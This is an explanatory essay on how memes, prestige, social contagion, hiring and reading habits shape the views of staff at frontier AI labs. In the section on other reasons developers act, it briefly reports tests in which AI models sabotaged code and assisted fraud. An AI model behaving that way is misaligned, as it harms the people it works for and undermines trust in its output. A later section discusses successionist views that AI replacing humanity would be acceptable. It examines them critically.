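# How culture and public debate influence the people who build AI

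## What does it mean to change AI developers' views through culture?

AI developers are the researchers, engineers and executives at frontier AI companies, also called AI labs, which build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies usually say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of their staff think AGI would pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

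Like anyone else, AI developers get their opinions partly from their work and partly from the culture around them, including novels they read as teenagers, podcasts, running jokes and essays that everyone they know seems to have read. Cultural influence on AI developers is the effect of such things on what they believe about AI, and through those beliefs on what they build, sell or refuse to sell. Many people try to influence developers this way, some to warn them and others to encourage them to move faster. AI companies also have their own messages for staff and recruits.

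### Who the developers are

Nobody has an exact count of the people who design and train the leading AI models, but several thousand is a fair guess from the available numbers. The data firm Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki left out managers and executives, and may have missed people because it used public information. Company headcounts include everyone. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had 4,500 in March and reportedly planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Many of these employees don't work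 on training models. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's.

A group's views can change by conversion, when members change their minds, or by selection, when different people join and leave. The two look alike from outside. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its current staff joined later. If average opinion there has changed since 2024, the newcomers could account for the whole difference without anyone having changed their mind.

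The phrase "the labs believe" therefore deserves distrust, especially because people in different positions can act on a belief in different ways. Executives sign contracts and set strategy. Senior researchers choose which methods to pursue, and they are scarce enough that rivals have offered packages of around $100 million to lure them away. Other staff can argue, protest or leave. Recruits mainly decide where to work, but a company needs them to build anything. Funders matter most at the start, when a single investor's conviction may decide whether a company survives, as happened at DeepMind.

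### Ideas, and other reasons to act

A meme, in Richard Dawkins's 1976 sense, is an idea, phrase or image that people copy from one another and that changes as it spreads. Internet jokes are one kind. Another is the phrase "permanent underclass," now used in San Francisco. Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews researchers there, explained it to the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She said young technology workers use it half-jokingly for people who will own no part of an AI company once machines do most of the work.

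Framing means presenting something in a way that emphasizes some of its features over others. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". People who stay often describe the same work as a race that will happen anyway, so a careful company should be near the front. Neither description has to be false, but calling the work a gamble leads listeners to ask who agreed to the risk, while calling it a race makes them think about who else might win.

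A channel is the medium or social setting through which an idea reaches someone. Coxon's was a series of social media posts that 100 million people saw, according to the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026). A lunch conversation with a respected colleague is also a channel, and though a remark made there reaches only one person, it may well influence that person more than the posts did.

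Four communities supply many of these ideas. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, an internet forum whose members developed many of the arguments about AI risk. AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, especially systems that might escape human control. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, has supplied much of the field's money and staff. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI and other technology developed faster. Its supporters helped turn "doomer", a label for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe, into an insult.

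Developers also act for reasons that have little to do with culture or public debate. One is technical evidence. In controlled tests at Anthropic, models sabotaged code and assisted fraud, and such results can be enough to worry a researcher. Another is money. Employees at Google DeepMind told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for companies about to go public, in the hope of becoming rich. Developers also face legal constraints. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance profit against the public good. Finally, developers follow orders from management. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 to put near-term revenue first and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. An engineer who drops a long project after such an order has not necessarily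 changed her views.

Cultural influence is hard to separate from the influence of evidence and money. A developer usually learns of a test result through someone else's retelling, which frames it. Money is worth more to a recruit who believes in the permanent underclass than to one who has never heard of it, so Sun thinks the meme helps explain why so much talent flows to a few companies. Cultural influence can also be rational, as when a book changes someone's mind because its argument is good.

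### Why anyone would aim at so few people

Frontier AI has only a handful of sellers and a small pool of people with the skills they need. Unusual personal convictions do not average out in a group that small, and Sun calls them "load bearing" for decisions about what gets built and who may buy it. In a market with thousands of sellers, one seller's scruples would change very little, because customers could buy elsewhere. Sun's example is the internet, which still runs on open protocols partly because early designers such as Vint Cerf believed that networks should connect across borders. The technology critic Tristan Harris gives a starker, popular version of the argument in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), where he speaks of "six people" who are determining the future for eight billion.

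Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them are enough to decide an ordinary matter, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. An independent trust limits their power by electing most of the board. Even so, changing the minds of four founders would change a great deal.

The usual objection is that competition and investors prevent those people from acting on what they believe. Anthropic once promised to pause development if the abilities of its models far outstripped its safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped the promise in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one company paused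 alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's leaders had not announced that the danger was gone. The company's financial commitments also limit its choices. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* notes that it has taken on $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and that many parts of its computing contracts are non-cancelable or require payment whether or not it uses the machines. The founders' special share protects them from being outvoted, but the company still has to meet those commitments.

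In another case, however, companies under similar pressure made different choices. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI models for classified work without the makers' own restrictions. Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed deals of this kind, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Sun traces the refusal to the personal beliefs of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The case cannot prove her right, because the companies differ in other ways, such as their customers and reputations, but it does show that competition had not determined their choices in advance. Sun adds that a company can stick to its principles as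 long as it has the best product.

The same episode shows how much the beliefs of employees below the leadership can affect a company's decisions. More than 580 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's deal. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months arguing against it internally and then resigned. Google kept the contract. Protest had worked there before. After the backlash over Project Maven, an earlier defense contract, Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew the pledge in 2025.

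These cases suggest that personal conviction has the most influence where a company can act alone and survive, as in turning away a customer. It has the least influence on the speed of development, because a company that pauses alone gives the lead to a rival. An executive's conviction also has far more influence than an engineer's. But "a rival will build it anyway" is a belief as well as a constraint. Developers pick it up from one another, and it may be more or less true. For someone who wants to slow the race, that belief may be a good place to start.

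### How soon, how dangerous, and what to do

A developer's view on AI has at least three parts: how soon powerful AI will come, how dangerous it will be, and what one should do given the other two. People in the field often summarize their view of the danger as P(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Each can change without the others changing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The two men largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon had decided to leave while Hubinger was still on the staff. Coxon drew the same distinction between whole companies. In The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By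 The End Of The Decade'*, he says that many people at OpenAI have not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understand them well but race anyway because they fear that someone less careful will get there first.

The view about action can be divided further into what everyone should do and what one developer should do alone. Amodei has called on AI companies around the world to slow the release of new capabilities, but his own company went on releasing models, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out. This may be hypocrisy, but a person would also act this way if they thought a joint slowdown would help and a solitary one would not.

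Trying to persuade developers with warnings about AI can backfire. A warning may convince a reader that powerful AI is near and dangerous, and the reader may respond by joining an AI lab, either to make the technology safer or to own some of it before it arrives. So a rise in researchers' P(doom) isn't evidence that they favor a pause.

### What a claim of influence has to establish

People say easily that a novel inspired a company or that a blog post changed a laboratory's course. Such a claim has four links:

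1. The person met the idea.
2. The person came to believe it.
3. The person acted on it.
4. Without the idea, the person would have acted differently.

Suppose an Anthropic researcher had resigned a month after Coxon. She almost certainly saw his posts, so the first link holds. The second link, that the posts changed her mind, is doubtful because she may have agreed with him for years, just as Hubinger's reply shows that he agreed, but not when he began to. If she said she left because of the danger, the third link, between her view and her resignation, looks sound, though people who leave with valuable shares have more than one reason. The fourth link, that she would not have resigned without the posts, is the hardest to establish, because she may have already drafted her letter in August, or a friend might have put the same argument to her in October.

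The claim is true only if all four links hold. If each is 70% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so a story in which every step sounds plausible can easily be false. A claim that culture changed the technology needs further support. Even if culture did change the researcher's decision, that decision may have had almost no effect on AI if the company filled her post with someone equally able.

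Different kinds of evidence suit different links. The rows below list them roughly from most to least trustworthy for a claim about a particular person or company. The exception is the fourth link, for which experiments are the most trustworthy.

| Evidence | Met the idea | Came to believe it | Acted on it | Would otherwise have acted differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private documents from the time | Strong | Strong | Strong | Fair, if they record the alternatives |
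| Experiments | None: the experimenter supplies the idea | Strong, for the participants | Weak: most record answers, not decisions at work | Strong, for the outcome measured |
| Surveys | Fair | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Later recollection | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| Mere timing | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

An experiment is useful for testing the fourth link because it has a comparison group of people who did not receive the idea, which helps estimate what would have happened without it. A survey can reach many developers but usually records their views at only one point in time. Hindsight distorts recollection, so a founder who has described a formative book in fifty interviews may no longer know how much it mattered. Timing is mainly useful for ruling out influence, since an idea that arrived after a decision cannot have caused it.

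Private documents rank high because public statements about AI can err in both directions. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. Sun describes the opposite temptation, in which an executive feigns concern about safety to hire the best researchers, who care about it. A published interview could therefore understate or overstate a leader's fear, and the text alone will seldom show which. Private messages have an audience too, and they usually become public because somebody leaked them or a court demanded them, so they aren't a random sample of what the person wrote. But a message written before the decision, to a colleague the writer had no need to impress, at least shows what the writer was willing to say before anyone knew the outcome.

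## How does an idea spread through a small professional community?

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced memes in *The Selfish Gene* to explain culture the way Darwin had explained living things. Natural selection needs copying, variation among the copies, and a tendency for some variants to leave more copies than others. Genes meet these conditions, and Dawkins argued that tunes, catchphrases and beliefs do too. People repeat an idea, alter it a little, and repeat some versions more than others. After enough rounds, the surviving versions are the ones people like to repeat, whether or not they are true or useful.

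The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks people mostly reconstruct the ideas they hear rather than copy them. A listener hears some words, works out what the speaker probably meant, and fills in the rest from what she already believes. In *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005), he wrote that communication is "not a xerox machine copying contents from one mind to another". In an earlier chapter, *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argued that two people's ideas can be nearly identical and causally connected without the second person having inherited the idea from the first.

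Suppose an engineer hears a colleague say "If we don't build it..." and finishes the sentence herself, because she knows who the competitors are. His remark prompted her belief, and their beliefs match, but most of the content of hers came from what she already knew about the industry. Engineers at ten companies could arrive at the same sentence this way. *The Trouble with Memes* adds that faithful transmission is the exception in culture. This is a problem for Dawkins's theory of memes, because selection cannot build on a small advantage if the next retelling erases it.

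Whether people copy ideas or reconstruct them matters to anyone who wants to persuade AI developers. If people copy, a catchy phrase helps a great deal, but if they reconstruct, the listener's existing beliefs matter more, and the same essay will produce different convictions in a physicist and a venture capitalist. The dispute is still open, partly because the usual experiments, in which people pass material along a chain, do not easily distinguish the two, as *A methodology for distinguishing copying and reconstruction in cultural transmission episodes* explains.

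Some strange ideas spread, even though they should die out if people reconstruct ideas into something that feels natural to them. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether argument could be the reason. They gave 226 students in Lyon, in 12 groups, puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In half the groups, students could discuss the puzzle with their neighbors, and the right answer spread. In the other groups, they could only look at their neighbors' answers, and the right answer spread little or not at all. In further experiments, the argument passed from person to person without loss. Telling people that a majority held the answer did not help it spread, and the authority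 of its source helped very little.

That is good news for open debate inside a company, but only about claims that people can check for themselves, as anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball problem once someone explains it. Some claims about AI are like this, such as those backed by a proof or by an experiment that a colleague can rerun. People can't check a forecast that AI will escape human control within ten years this way, so they need some other way to decide whether to believe it.

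### Whom people copy

An idea can spread through prestige bias, the tendency to copy the views of people whom others respect. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) argues that natural selection favored learners who could pick out the most successful people and copy them. Those learners then had a reason to flatter the people they copied, because it let them stay close enough to watch. Newcomers who cannot yet judge skill can start by copying the people others flatter. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige, which people grant freely, from dominance, which rests on force or threats. A research director who is brilliant and can also fire people has some of each, so when people agree with her in meetings, it is hard to tell whether they do so out of respect or fear of losing their jobs.

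The shortcut makes most sense where success is hard to observe. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other people had looked at each design. They favored the designs that drew attention, although attention was unrelated to success, and they kept using it as a guide even after the experimenters showed them the designs' actual scores. Experts can be swayed by prestige too. In another study, art experts thought more highly of pictures after hearing that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art, while laypeople's opinions hardly changed.

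A researcher can test a colleague's training trick within days but has no such test for his estimate that AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The theory therefore implies that prestige should matter most on the questions AI developers disagree about most, which are how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The evidence for this is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Jiménez and Mesoudi call the support for prestige bias "mixed". In one study, people liked quotations no more when they were attributed to someone famous. *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments* (2020) reports the result of Jiménez and Mesoudi's own online experiment. Unlike junior employees, however, the participants didn't depend on the speaker's good opinion for their careers.

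### How many people it takes

News usually spreads on first hearing. An engineer who hears from one colleague that a rival has released a new model passes it on without waiting to hear it from a second. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) calls this a simple contagion. In a complex contagion, people adopt an idea or a behavior only after encountering it in two or more other people.

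People can easily confuse the number of sources of an idea with the number of exposures to it. In a simple contagion, if each exposure has a probability P of succeeding, the chance that at least one of E exposures succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^E. If P is 10%, ten conversations with the same enthusiast have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of success. In a complex contagion, those ten conversations have no effect because they all come from one person, but one conversation with each of two enthusiasts may be enough.

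Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need to hear from several sources before they adopt an idea or behavior. Some actions, such as a strike, work only if others take part. A surprising claim becomes more credible when separate people confirm it. People see an action as more legitimate when their friends already do it. Feelings also build up in a crowd. At least the first three reasons apply to an engineer deciding whether to tell her team that their project is dangerous.

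Sociologists have long valued "long ties", the links between people who have no friends in common, because they carry news well. One villager with a cousin in the city is enough to bring word of jobs at the factory. But a long tie supplies only one source, and Centola and Macy showed with formal models that complex contagions, which people adopt only after hearing from several sources, depend on wide bridges, meaning several ties between the same two groups. However many people saw Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic, he was still only one source for a reader whose colleagues all disagreed with him.

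*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that long ties do speed an idea's spread if people occasionally adopt it with less support than they normally need. Now and then, a long tie carries the idea into a new group, where ordinary reinforcement can spread it further. Whether a campaigner should build dense connections within one circle or sparse ones between many therefore depends on how strictly people hold out for the support they normally need, and it is hard to say how strictly AI researchers do.

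Complex contagion is also in tension with prestige bias, the tendency to copy people whom others respect. Prestige bias implies that ideas should spread outward from the famous, but Centola (2020), in *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery*, reports that many social contagions move from the edge of a network toward its center. One possible reason is that people with more contacts need to see more of them adopt an idea first. Suppose that everyone adopts an idea once a quarter of their contacts have done so. A junior researcher with eight contacts needs two of them to adopt it, while a chief scientist with 200 contacts needs 50, and until then hears mostly from people who have not adopted it. The two accounts are compatible if famous people tend to adopt ideas late and then lead many others to adopt them.

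### Speaking up and signing

A person may believe something for years before saying it in a meeting. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) asked how private inclinations add up to a collective act. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, rumors and walking out of a boring lecture as well.

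In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter, because nobody else would join after seeing only one. That change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

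In general, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or less. If a share r has joined, a share F(r) will have joined after the next round, and the process stops where F(r) = r. This rule does not use the average threshold, so two groups with the same average can behave very differently. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people riot if the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, but nearly everyone riots if it is just above that value.

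Suppose that 100 employees all think their company is about to release a model too early, and that each will say so once enough colleagues have. Management may hear from one of them or from all 100, so the number who speak up is a poor guide to how many agree. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before they joined than teachers with tenure, because being one of a few strikers is riskier for them. For the same reason, an engineer whose visa depends on her job will probably wait longer to speak up than a colleague who is already rich.

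Friends can change whether a person joins in. Granovetter describes someone who will join a crowd once 50% of its members have acted. If 48 of 100 people have acted and he weighs them all equally, he stays out. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom have acted, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, he counts 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

An open letter that displays its signatures as they arrive works like the riot, since each potential signer looks at the current count. With the second crowd, it would stall at one name. But an organizer could ask people privately how many co-signers they would need, and publish only when the list was long enough to satisfy everyone on it. The second crowd would then produce 100 names, because even its most cautious member needs only 99 others. The stalled letter would understate support, but a long list can overstate it, since the last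 people to sign may have done so mainly because everyone else had. The number of names on the letter against Google's Pentagon contract is therefore a poor measure of how many employees objected to the contract, and how strongly.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces the fixed rule with a probability of joining, 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is a person's threshold, L is the percentage who have already joined, and m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, a person with threshold 2 who sees one participant has a 45% chance of joining at each step, so the gap that stopped Granovetter's second crowd seldom causes a long delay. A little randomness made outcomes more predictable overall, and it could start a cascade in a group with too few instigators to begin one otherwise.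 Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's paper contained no empirical test. His model is more useful for showing why behavior can be a misleading guide to opinions than for predicting when a company's staff will revolt.

### Changed minds and changed staff

In Granovetter's model, people act differently although nobody's opinion has changed. A company's average opinion can also shift through selection alone, when new hires hold different views from the existing staff. Suppose 50 of a lab's 200 employees (25%) are concerned about existential risk, and the lab hires 800 more people, of whom 480 (60%) are concerned. The concerned share of employees more than doubles, from 25% to 53%, without anyone changing their mind. If the recruits had resembled the original staff, 280 of the 750 unconcerned employees would have had to change their minds to reach the same share.

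Surveying the original 200 again could help tell the two apart, but departures can also change the result. If 50 of the 150 unconcerned veterans leave, the share of concerned people among the remaining veterans rises from 25% to 33%, again without anyone changing their mind. Only a survey that follows the same people over time, including those who quit, can tell the two apart.

Universities are a rare case where researchers could use real data to separate ideas that spread through hiring from ideas that existing staff pick up. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) traced five research topics through North American computer science departments, using the publications of 2,583 professors. Each time a topic reached a new department, they checked whether a newly hired professor had brought it or an existing one had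 taken it up. Hiring accounted for 88 of 241 arrivals, or 37%. In 81% of those cases, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one, but most new professors move in that direction anyway.

Some topics would arrive with a new hire by coincidence, so Morgan and colleagues compared their counts with counts from randomly shuffled paper titles. Hiring mattered more than chance would explain for four topics. The exception was deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models. 35% of its arrivals came through hiring, compared with the 34% expected by chance. Gaps in the data could have hidden an effect. Morgan and colleagues also suggest that deep learning was so popular that many existing professors took it up. That would be conversion, though of a limited sort, since a professor can start publishing on a fashionable topic without changing any deep conviction.

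The evidence about AI companies comes mostly from conversations. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that a friend doing an AI doctorate at Berkeley said about half of her cohort was finishing early to take jobs at AI labs. Sun also thinks the insult "doomer" mainly affects young people's career choices, by making safety work look low-status. If she is right, a meme can change a lab by influencing who joins, without persuading any of its employees. Selection at a company often means that conversion took place earlier, at a university or on a forum where the recruits formed their opinions.

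Selection can also trigger the other mechanisms. An employee who would voice her worries only if half of her colleagues shared them would have kept quiet when the lab had 200 people. After the hiring she might speak up, and her old teammates might conclude that she had changed her mind.

### Ideas that suit the builder

These mechanisms depend little on what an idea says, but Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that content matters a great deal because some ideas meet a particular need of people who build AI. In his account, most people who make AI more capable know the basic case that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. This conflict produces cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. An idea that removes the discomfort will appeal to them, and they will pass it on whether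 or not it is true. Nobody needs to design such an idea, because people keep recombining old ones until some combination relieves the discomfort.

Kulveit also lists other sources of discomfort, such as grief about becoming obsolete and the wish to be on the winning side of history. He expects the most successful ideas to let builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Many familiar justifications meet part of this need. For example, "It's better if the good guys develop AGI" makes the builder a hero, and "the risk is not that high" removes the conflict.

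Kulveit's main case is successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Some successionists would have AI systems make the important decisions while people live on. Others would accept a world without people, provided the AIs' lives were worth living. Both views let people see what had looked like a catastrophe as an achievement. He traces successionism to older ideas: contempt for humans as "dumb apes"; the moral campaign against prejudice, now extended to machines; and the belief that progress has a direction nobody can alter. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", a comparison that makes replacement easier to accept because parents are usually content for their children to outlive them.

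Sun has met people who talk like this. One man at a conference told her he worried less about what would happen to humans than about "what if the monkeys are still running the show", and by monkeys he meant people. Another influential figure was more curious about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. Sun calls such views "successionist-lite". She says they are niche and doesn't think they are common inside the labs. The researchers she interviews more often say that AI will cure diseases and make everyone rich, or that someone will build it anyway. She spoke to the successionists off the record, so nobody else can check how serious they were. She also grants that people in Silicon Valley often say things for effect.

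### Does the theory predict anything?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments on Kulveit's essay that one could write much the same post about AI safety. The belief that AI will probably kill everyone can also be comforting. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that it lets people feel they possess a momentous secret. Another commenter wondered whether believing doom is nearly certain might be restful, since nobody could blame you for failing to prevent it. Ngo also thought it bad form to psychoanalyze opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit conceded that he should have used several examples and said he also had notes on the "doom" side. But he maintained that successionism needs a special explanation, because it does not help anyone predict or do anything, and because almost no philosophers defend the versions he describes.

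That last reply assumes that the arguments for successionism are bad, which a successionist would dispute. Showing that a belief is comfortable can weaken only one kind of evidence for it, and cannot show that it is false. If people in AI labs would believe that "someone will build it anyway" whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is no reason to accept it, but the existence of their competitors still might be.

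A psychological explanation should make predictions that could fail. Francisco Gil-White, who helped develop the theory of prestige, complained in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)* that memetics suffers from confused concepts and too little empirical work. Kulveit does make one testable claim, that the discomfort should grow as AGI gets nearer and be stronger in people who are socially closer to those developing it. If so, comforting ideas should be more common inside the labs than among equally well-informed outsiders, and more common now than ten years ago.

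There is little good evidence for testing Kulveit's claim that discomfort spread successionist ideas. He supports it with quotations, which show that the ideas exist but not why they spread. Moravec was writing about mind children in the 1980s, when no company was close to AGI and the builder's conflict should have been slight, so discomfort may explain a recent rise in successionism but hardly its origin. Kulveit expects successionism to be less common than milder justifications, so Sun's impression that it is rare within the labs does not count against his account. Evan Hubinger, who shared Coxon's fears but stayed at Anthropic, seems to be living with the conflict unresolved, but Kulveit also counts "it's necessary to be close to the game to advance safety" as a way of resolving it. If every reason for staying counts as relief from discomfort, no employee could be a counterexample.

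A better test would survey people when a lab offers them a job and again two years later, and compare those who accepted with those who declined. If Kulveit is right, those who accepted should become more convinced that AGI is inevitable, or that their own employer is the right one to build it, and the change should be largest among those who were most worried at the start. If selection explains the difference between the groups, it should already exist when the offer is made and should not grow. People inside the labs may also change their views because of something they learn there, in which case showing the same evidence to those who declined should persuade them too.

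## Which books, media and social circles carry ideas into AI companies?

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking people with job offers from AI labs what they read, watch and listen to. The evidence comes from small interview studies, remarks by executives, and writers who go to the same parties as the developers. It is fairly good evidence that an idea reached people in the industry, but much weaker evidence of how the idea affected them.

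### Fiction and film

Technology executives talk readily about the novels they love. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has named *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's story of hackers in an Orwellian Los Angeles. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, cites Iain M. Banks's Culture series, about a utopia often run by powerful AIs. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, took the names of three SpaceX landing drones from the same books. These examples show that the men encountered the novels' ideas, but not whether the novels changed any decision about AI. A famous person may also mention a favorite novel partly because of what it suggests about him.

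Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, thinks fiction very rarely influences invention directly. Her example in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) is Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people often credit his stories with the idea. His fiction about a space elevator did lead Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, to spend six months with scientists at a national laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that could haul things into space.

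Dillon therefore looked for less spectacular effects. McCarty (2022) points out in *AI & SF?* that people had remarked on the link between AI and science fiction for decades, but empirical studies were lacking. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 practicing AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading for a pilot study, *What AI researchers read*. They combined the answers with existing evidence and identified six roles for literature.

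| Role | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a cooler interface |
| Career choice | Isaac Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like his character Susan Calvin |
| Community formation | Two communal areas at a major British AI center bear the names of Asimov and Banks |
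| Science communication | Researchers use films such as *The Terminator* to explain to the public what their work is not |
| Ethical thinking | Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* helped one researcher to reflect on her or his own conduct |
| Picturing future societies | Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy offered detailed models of where research might lead |

Most of these effects are modest. The network team had its research ideas before *Neuromancer* came out. A roboticist who often has to explain that her machine is not the Terminator needs to know the film, whatever she thinks of it. The names of the communal areas may matter more than they seem to, because one researcher took them as a sign that she should read those authors. A newcomer in her position reads Banks to learn what her colleagues admire. Dillon worries that a shared reading list like this also excludes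 people, especially if, as the interviews suggest, most of it was written by white British and American men.

The last role in the table is the most relevant to views about AGI. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish imagination, or what people can picture, from expectation, or what they think is likely. They interviewed young adults, not developers, but the distinction applies to both. A novel can give a researcher a detailed picture of life without work and not change how likely she thinks that life is. Nobody in Dillon's examples started or stopped fearing AI because of a story.

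Twenty interviews can show some of the ways fiction matters but not how often it does, and Dillon says the six roles need further testing. The researchers worked in Britain, while most frontier companies are American. People who agree to discuss their reading also tend to find some use for it. Fleischmann and Templeton had a similar problem in 2009, when they interviewed 14 scientists and engineers at a NASA center about their choice of career for *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*. Science fiction was one of ten groups of influences, along with the space program, the job market, family and luck. Fleischmann and Templeton called such inquiries "highly speculative" because people often can't separate the many influences on a decision. For example, someone who read robot stories as a child because they already loved robots may, decades later, remember the stories more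 easily than the earlier interest.

### Blogs, forums and X

Developers have a practical reason to follow one another online. *How Data Scientists Review the Scholarly Literature* (Mysore, 2023) found that data scientists rely on their peers, online and in person, to keep up with research. AI developers face the same volume of papers. An engineer who follows colleagues on X (formerly Twitter) to hear about new training methods will also see their jokes, forecasts and quarrels without looking for them.

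In a New York Times essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) wrote that most people she knows in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed". The essay reached researchers at every major lab, who sent her kind notes, according to her *notes on AI, labor, and China*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a thread in favor of AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a rebuttal of the permanent underclass theory. But most of the replies were not presented as answers to Sun, and only timing connects Altman's thread to her essay.

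Much of that essay came from lab researchers, who had told Sun in private that they feared for ordinary workers. A researcher who half-believed the same thing could then read it in a national newspaper and take the article as independent confirmation, even though its sources may have been colleagues. A newspaper can thus make one circle of friends look like several sources, which matters if developers adopt an idea only after hearing it from several people.

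Executives write for the same readers. In a 2021 blog post, Altman predicted that within decades AI would do almost any job and shift power from labor to capital. Dario Amodei published an essay of roughly 20,000 words on the risks of AI in January 2026. Their employees presumably read such posts more carefully than an outsider's, since the posts may describe what the company will do next.

The evidence about X comes mostly from people who use it a lot. In *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, Sun compiled a glossary of the slang that filled her timeline in 2025, and quotes a running joke, "My mutuals run the world" (mutuals are accounts that follow each other). But an algorithm chose those posts for her, and it may have chosen quite different ones for an engineer at DeepMind. Outsiders can't count how many lab employees saw a given joke, though X could.

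### Podcasts

Some podcasts are about the developers' own scene. Jayden Clark hosts one called *Members of Technical Staff*, after a job title common at AI labs. On another show, Core Memory, he discussed themed parties, online discourse and the "permanent underclass". Sun discussed that phrase on several podcasts in spring 2026. The host of the cryptocurrency show that published Bankless' *AI Populism* (2026) introduced the phrase as one his listeners knew all too well.

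An engineer who heard Sun on three shows would still have heard Sun's ideas from only one person, unless the hosts agreed with them. But a long conversation leaves room for objections and replies that wouldn't fit in a post, so we might expect podcasts to change minds, though this doesn't show that they do.

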